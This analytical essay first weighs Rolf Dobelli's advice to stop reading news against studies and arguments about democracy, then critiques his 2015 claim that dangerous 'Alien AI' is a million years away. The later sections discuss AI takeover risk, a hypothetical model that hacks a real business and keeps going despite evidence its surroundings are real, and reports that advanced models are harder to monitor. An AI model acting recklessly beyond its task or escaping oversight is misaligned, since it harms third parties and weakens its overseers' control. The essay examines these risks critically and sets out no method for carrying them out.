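The best way to test Dobelli's advice is to change what people read and measure the effects. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, did something close to this during the 2022 French presidential election. They had 1,117 people deactivate their Facebook accounts and compared them with 1,129 who did not, according to Scimex's *Deleting your Facebook may increase your well-being but reduce your political knowledge*. Those who left Facebook reported slightly higher well-being but knew less about politics. They also gave up their friends' photographs and arguments, so the improvement in well-being may have little to do with news.

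In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) had people add news instead. They asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks with notifications on. Some followed news organizations, and others followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art. The news group learned more about current affairs. They also became better at telling true stories from false ones, according to UC Davis' *Mainstream News in Your Feed Sharpens Fact-Checking Skills*.

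Dobelli distinguishes facts from understanding, so he could reply that the participants had only collected more facts. But their improvement at recognizing false stories is evidence against his claim that reading news to understand the world is worse than reading nothing. The experiment also used news pushed to people online, the kind he likes least.

The advice may suit heavy news readers better than light ones. Dobelli's 10,000 stories a year come to about 27 a day, and someone who reads that many could probably drop most of them without losing much. Someone who reads two a day has much less to gain. *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the opposite concern to Dobelli's, that most people see too little news and know too little about politics as a result.

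When The Irish Times asked why anyone should believe him, Dobelli suggested trying a life without news for 30, 60 or 90 days. People who try this can reasonably judge whether they feel calmer, but they will struggle to judge what they have missed, because they cannot count the useful stories they never saw. Dobelli's own warning about survivorship bias applies to this test.

### Democracy without news

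Within a week of the Guardian article, the columnist Madeleine Bunting wrote in the same paper that Dobelli's ideas were dangerous. Danny Rubin, who ran a blog about learning from the news, gave nine reasons on HuffPost to follow the news. Some are slight, such as the lessons on dressing for a job interview that he drew from a Justin Timberlake performance. It is harder to dismiss his points that voters need to know about the candidates before an election and that people in the path of a storm need warnings they can trust.

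Dobelli told The Irish Times that the main objection he heard in Germany and Switzerland was about democracy. He answered that the ancient Athenians informed themselves by talking in the agora, the public square, and that Montesquieu, Hume and Rousseau conceived modern democracy without needing news. But he also said in The Correspondent that Europe had hundreds of daily newspapers within a few decades of 1650, well before these philosophers wrote, and Hume wrote an essay on the liberty of the press. Athenian citizens could also walk to the assembly and watch it make decisions, which few modern voters can do.

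Journalists also monitor people in power, whether or not any particular reader acts on the news. The blog post *No, the news is not information junk food* argues that local corruption rises where there is no strong local news outlet. In 2010 James Snyder and David Strömberg similarly found that members of the US Congress who received less local press coverage did less work for their districts.

Dobelli agrees that society needs investigative journalism and suggests that small payments from readers, foundations or even governments could fund it. He thinks long articles and books suit it better than news does. Yet Watergate, his best example, came to light largely through a long series of daily newspaper reports.

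He also assures readers that friends and colleagues will tell them about anything important. This can work well as long as those people follow the news. One of Caplan's readers, a teacher, ignored the news because his "news junkie" students passed on whatever might interest him, which they could not have done if they had taken Dobelli's advice too. A review in the Deccan Herald agrees with Dobelli that dependence on advertising encourages clickbait, but advises people to support good journalism and drop the rest.

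Dobelli keeps informed through regular "news lunches" with experts, which he can arrange more easily than most people because he founded WORLD.MINDS. His POLITICO interviews are similar conversations, and as long discussions with experienced statesmen they resemble the journalism he recommends. But the interview with Olmert appeared nine days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Dobelli could hardly have prepared for it without following events in some way, and anyone who kept to his ban on print and online newspapers would not have read it.

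## How Dobelli came to write on AI, and what he argued

Dobelli set out his position on AI in *Self-Aware AI* (Dobelli, 2015), an essay of about a thousand words. He called the widespread fear that AI will endanger humanity and take over the world "irrational", and predicted that AI would not evolve self-awareness for "literally a thousand years".

### Edge and its question for 2015

Brockman put his annual Edge question to a network of friends and clients, posted the answers together and later published them as a book. His question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?" According to a press article collected on Edge, 186 people replied with more than 130,000 words, or about 700 words each.

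In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Many of Brockman's contributors were calmer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett mocked the idea of a robot takeover as an urban legend, while the astrophysicist John Mather expected real AI quite soon because so much money was going into it. *What to Think About Machines That Think*, a 2015 Marginalian article on the book, quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson as doubting that thinking machines were likely in the foreseeable future. Dobelli was not alone in his scepticism, but he tried to support it with a calculation.

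### How a writer came to answer it

Dobelli had no background in AI research. His Edge member page describes him as a writer and entrepreneur, and mentions his columns on thinking errors and his book reviews for the Washington Post. His lack of an AI background was not unusual, since Brockman also invited musicians, curators and journalists.

Dobelli had already answered the 2013 question, about what people should worry about. *The Paradox Of Material Progress* (Dobelli, 2013) argued that technology will make most goods available to everyone but cannot multiply the ones that confer status, such as a private audience with the Pope. In *General Standardization Theory* (2017), he suggested that shared standards help large groups of strangers cooperate. The page of his website with the 2017 answer also reprints the AI essay, without later comment, and he does not appear to have published anything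 more on AI.

Neither Dobelli nor Brockman seems to have explained how the first invitation came about. Taleb wrote on his website, Fooled by Randomness, that he had introduced Dobelli to his literary agent, whom he did not name. The agent was almost certainly Brockman, since Publishers Weekly lists him as the agent in its reviews of both Taleb's *Antifragile* (2012) and Dobelli's *The Art of Thinking Clearly*.

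Being a client could have been enough to get Dobelli invited, but he also knew Edge contributors through his own community, ZURICH.MINDS. A biography on Wisconsin Public Radio's website lists Dennett, Taleb and the science writer Matt Ridley as part of it. Any of these connections might have led him to Edge, but there is no evidence of which one did. Taleb probably played no part in the 2015 invitation, since he had broken with Dobelli by then.

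### Humanoid AI and Alien AI

Dobelli thinks AI can develop in two ways. The first, which he calls Humanoid AI, extends human thinking. People give it a narrow task with a clear goal, such as balancing an electrical grid or recognizing faces, and it may do the job better than they could, with fewer thinking errors. But it has no concept of itself. He says people will always understand either what its solutions achieve or how it works inside. If the code becomes too tangled for one person to follow, he says, they can turn it off and write a more elegant version.

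Alien AI would be a radically new kind of thinking, with abilities that people could not understand. Dobelli accepts that it could outsmart and enslave humanity, perhaps without anyone noticing, but he argues that people cannot build it. Whatever they create will reflect their own goals and values, and so stay close to human thinking. He argues that alien AI would have to emerge through real evolution, not the evolutionary algorithms that programmers use.

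He also considers whether a very clever Humanoid AI could design an Alien one. He rules this out by citing Orgel's Second Rule, the chemist Leslie Orgel's maxim that "evolution is cleverer than you are". Biologists usually quote it against people who conclude that something could not have evolved because they cannot imagine how. Dobelli uses it to claim instead that no designer can do what evolution does. Engineering evidence only partly supports this claim. Nobody has built a machine that repairs and reproduces itself like a sparrow, but aeroplanes carry hundreds of people across oceans, something no bird can do.

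### Working out the million years

According to Dobelli, evolution starts wherever there are replicators, variation and selection, so he asks how long it would take in silicon. Getting from complex cells to human thought took about two billion years and a large part of the Earth's biomass. He thinks half that time might have been enough, or even a tenth with a lot of luck. He then imagines covering the globe with 10^30 cell-sized computer chips and letting them communicate and fight. He sees no reason why this evolution would be more than 100 to 1,000 times faster than the biological kind.

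Dividing the biological time by the speed-up gives the time for Alien AI to appear:

| Time biology needed | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Speed-up needed for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion years | 20 million years | 2 million years | 2 million |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1 million years | 1 million |
| 200 million years | 2 million years | 200,000 years | 200,000 |

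Dobelli's own result is "roughly a million years". His main case gives 2 to 20 million, so he rounded in favour of faster AI. His headline leaves even more room for error, because even the shortest time in the table is 200 times longer than a thousand years. For the lucky case to fit into a thousand years, silicon evolution would have to be 200,000 times faster than biological evolution, which would shrink a 25-year human generation to about an hour.

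He gives little support for the speed-up itself. He compares the four cores of an Intel i7 processor with the massive parallelism of living cells, but by 2015 researchers were training AI on graphics chips with thousands of simpler cores. A program can also copy itself in seconds, but each copy has to run long enough to show whether it is any good, which takes computing power.

Dobelli has some support on this point from the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), they estimated the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems by brute force. They concluded that even another century of hardware progress at the historical rate might not supply enough.

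They also describe a selection effect that could mean Dobelli's two billion years is too short. Only a species that has evolved intelligence can ask how long it took. Even if that happened on just one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would look back on a history in which every step succeeded. This is the survivorship bias that Dobelli describes in his own book, applied to planets, so evolution might usually take far longer than it did on Earth, or never produce intelligence at all. But the selection effect doesn't explain why octopuses and crows became fairly intelligent on separate branches of evolution, since people would be here to ask the question even if those animals had not. Some of the steps were therefore probably not so unlikely.

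But this supports Dobelli's argument only if dangerous AI has to evolve blindly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution was not directed at intelligence, and that much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Engineers can aim at intelligence directly.

### Training is neither construction nor evolution

Dobelli leaves out how today's AI is made. A neural network contains many adjustable values, often billions. During training, a computer gives the network an example, measures the error in its output and calculates which way to change each value to reduce that error. It then changes all the values slightly and repeats the process many times. Engineers write this procedure and choose the data, but the network's abilities emerge from the training, and engineers sometimes discover them only by testing the finished network.

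Training differs from construction in Dobelli's sense because nobody designs the finished network part by part. It also lacks most of what he requires for evolution. There is usually one network rather than a population of competing replicators, and the computer calculates the changes, whereas mutations are random. Because training is directed in this way, the time biological evolution took is very weak evidence of how long training will take. By 2015 the best programs for recognizing faces, one of his examples of Humanoid AI, were already neural networks.

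Dobelli could reply that a network trained on human writing will still think much as people do. This is plausible only up to a point, because a system can learn from people without sharing their goals. In a passage from the same collection quoted by The Marginalian, the inventor Danny Hillis wrote that people designed governments and corporations to serve them, yet these developed goals of their own. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, predicted the opposite of Dobelli. He was almost certain that people would manufacture an "alien intelligence" within 200 years.

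Dobelli's later essay *General Standardization Theory* also weakens his claim that people cannot build what they do not understand. In it he observed that a three-year-old with interlocking toy bricks can build as high as an adult, because the shape of the bricks corrects errors in placing them. The right parts and procedures can therefore let builders make things well beyond their own skill.

### How much the calculation can reassure

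Dobelli admits that he might be wrong, since he is applying human thinking to something that people by definition cannot understand. But he does not allow for this doubt in his conclusion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained the difficulty in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks that combine low probability with high stakes. When an argument makes an event look extremely unlikely, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the argument is flawed:

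P(event) = P(event, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that Dobelli's model is right, and thinks that if it is wrong, there is an even chance that AI capable of taking over will arrive within a thousand years. The case where the model is right adds almost nothing to the total probability, but the case where it is wrong adds 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the large margin in the table should do little to reassure anyone who has real doubts about the model. Worrying about a 5% chance of losing control of the world is not irrational.

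### Whether a dangerous AI has to be alien

Dobelli's title is about self-awareness, but he writes that Alien AI, though most likely conscious, "need not be". By his own account, an AI could take over without being conscious. It is also unclear why such an AI would have to be alien. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. A machine that capably pursues the wrong goal could do great harm even if its thinking were ordinary.

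If Humanoid AI goes wrong, Dobelli says, the "screw-ups" will be ours, because of software bugs or because we relied on it too much. He credits the point about reliance to Dennett, whose answer to the 2015 question warned of "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Dennett's examples include satellite navigation and the internet, which is not an intelligent agent in the usual sense but could cause panic within days if it collapsed. He did not object to leaving dull work to machines, as long as people kept up their own skills and did not overestimate what the machines understood.

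This is the most useful part of Dobelli's essay, but it does not cover every way AI could go wrong. Suppose a company tests whether an AI model can break into computers. The testers tell the model that it is in a simulation, but they have mistakenly connected it to the internet, and it attacks a real business. This would fit Dobelli's warning well, because people made the error and trusted a barrier that was not there.

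The case would fit less well if the model had evidence that its surroundings were real and carried on anyway. It would still be working on a task that people had set. But a programmer cannot fix recklessness learned in training by finding and correcting a line of code, and blaming people for it does not limit the damage.

### Narrow and understandable

Dobelli said that Humanoid AI's solutions would "always fit a narrow domain". That described most AI in 2015 but is no longer true. General-purpose models such as Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, can write essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs.

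Dobelli's claim that people will understand AI's solutions holds up better in some fields than in others. He required only that people understand either what a solution achieves or how the AI works inside. A mathematical proof can meet that standard because experts can check each step. With a medical recommendation or a business plan, people may have to trust the result without knowing how the AI reached it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Dobelli's remedy of writing a more elegant version does not help much, because retraining a network produces another that is just as hard to read.

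He did better with his forecast that AI agents might serve as doctors within a couple of decades. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers described a system that worked through difficult published cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Its diagnosis was correct in about 85% of cases, compared with about 20% for physicians who had to work without reference materials. Cases on paper leave out much of a doctor's work, such as examining the patient, but only ten years had passed since Dobelli's forecast.

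### Self-awareness

His main prediction is much harder to check, because researchers have no agreed test for self-awareness. If it means only that a system can represent itself, current models have at least some self-awareness, since their output can describe what they are and sometimes mentions that they are being tested. This already casts doubt on Dobelli's claim that Humanoid AI would have no self-concept.

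If it means inner experience, the people who build AI disagree. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Dobelli would presumably agree with Suleyman, but Suleyman's view is about current systems and doesn't support a forecast for the next thousand years.
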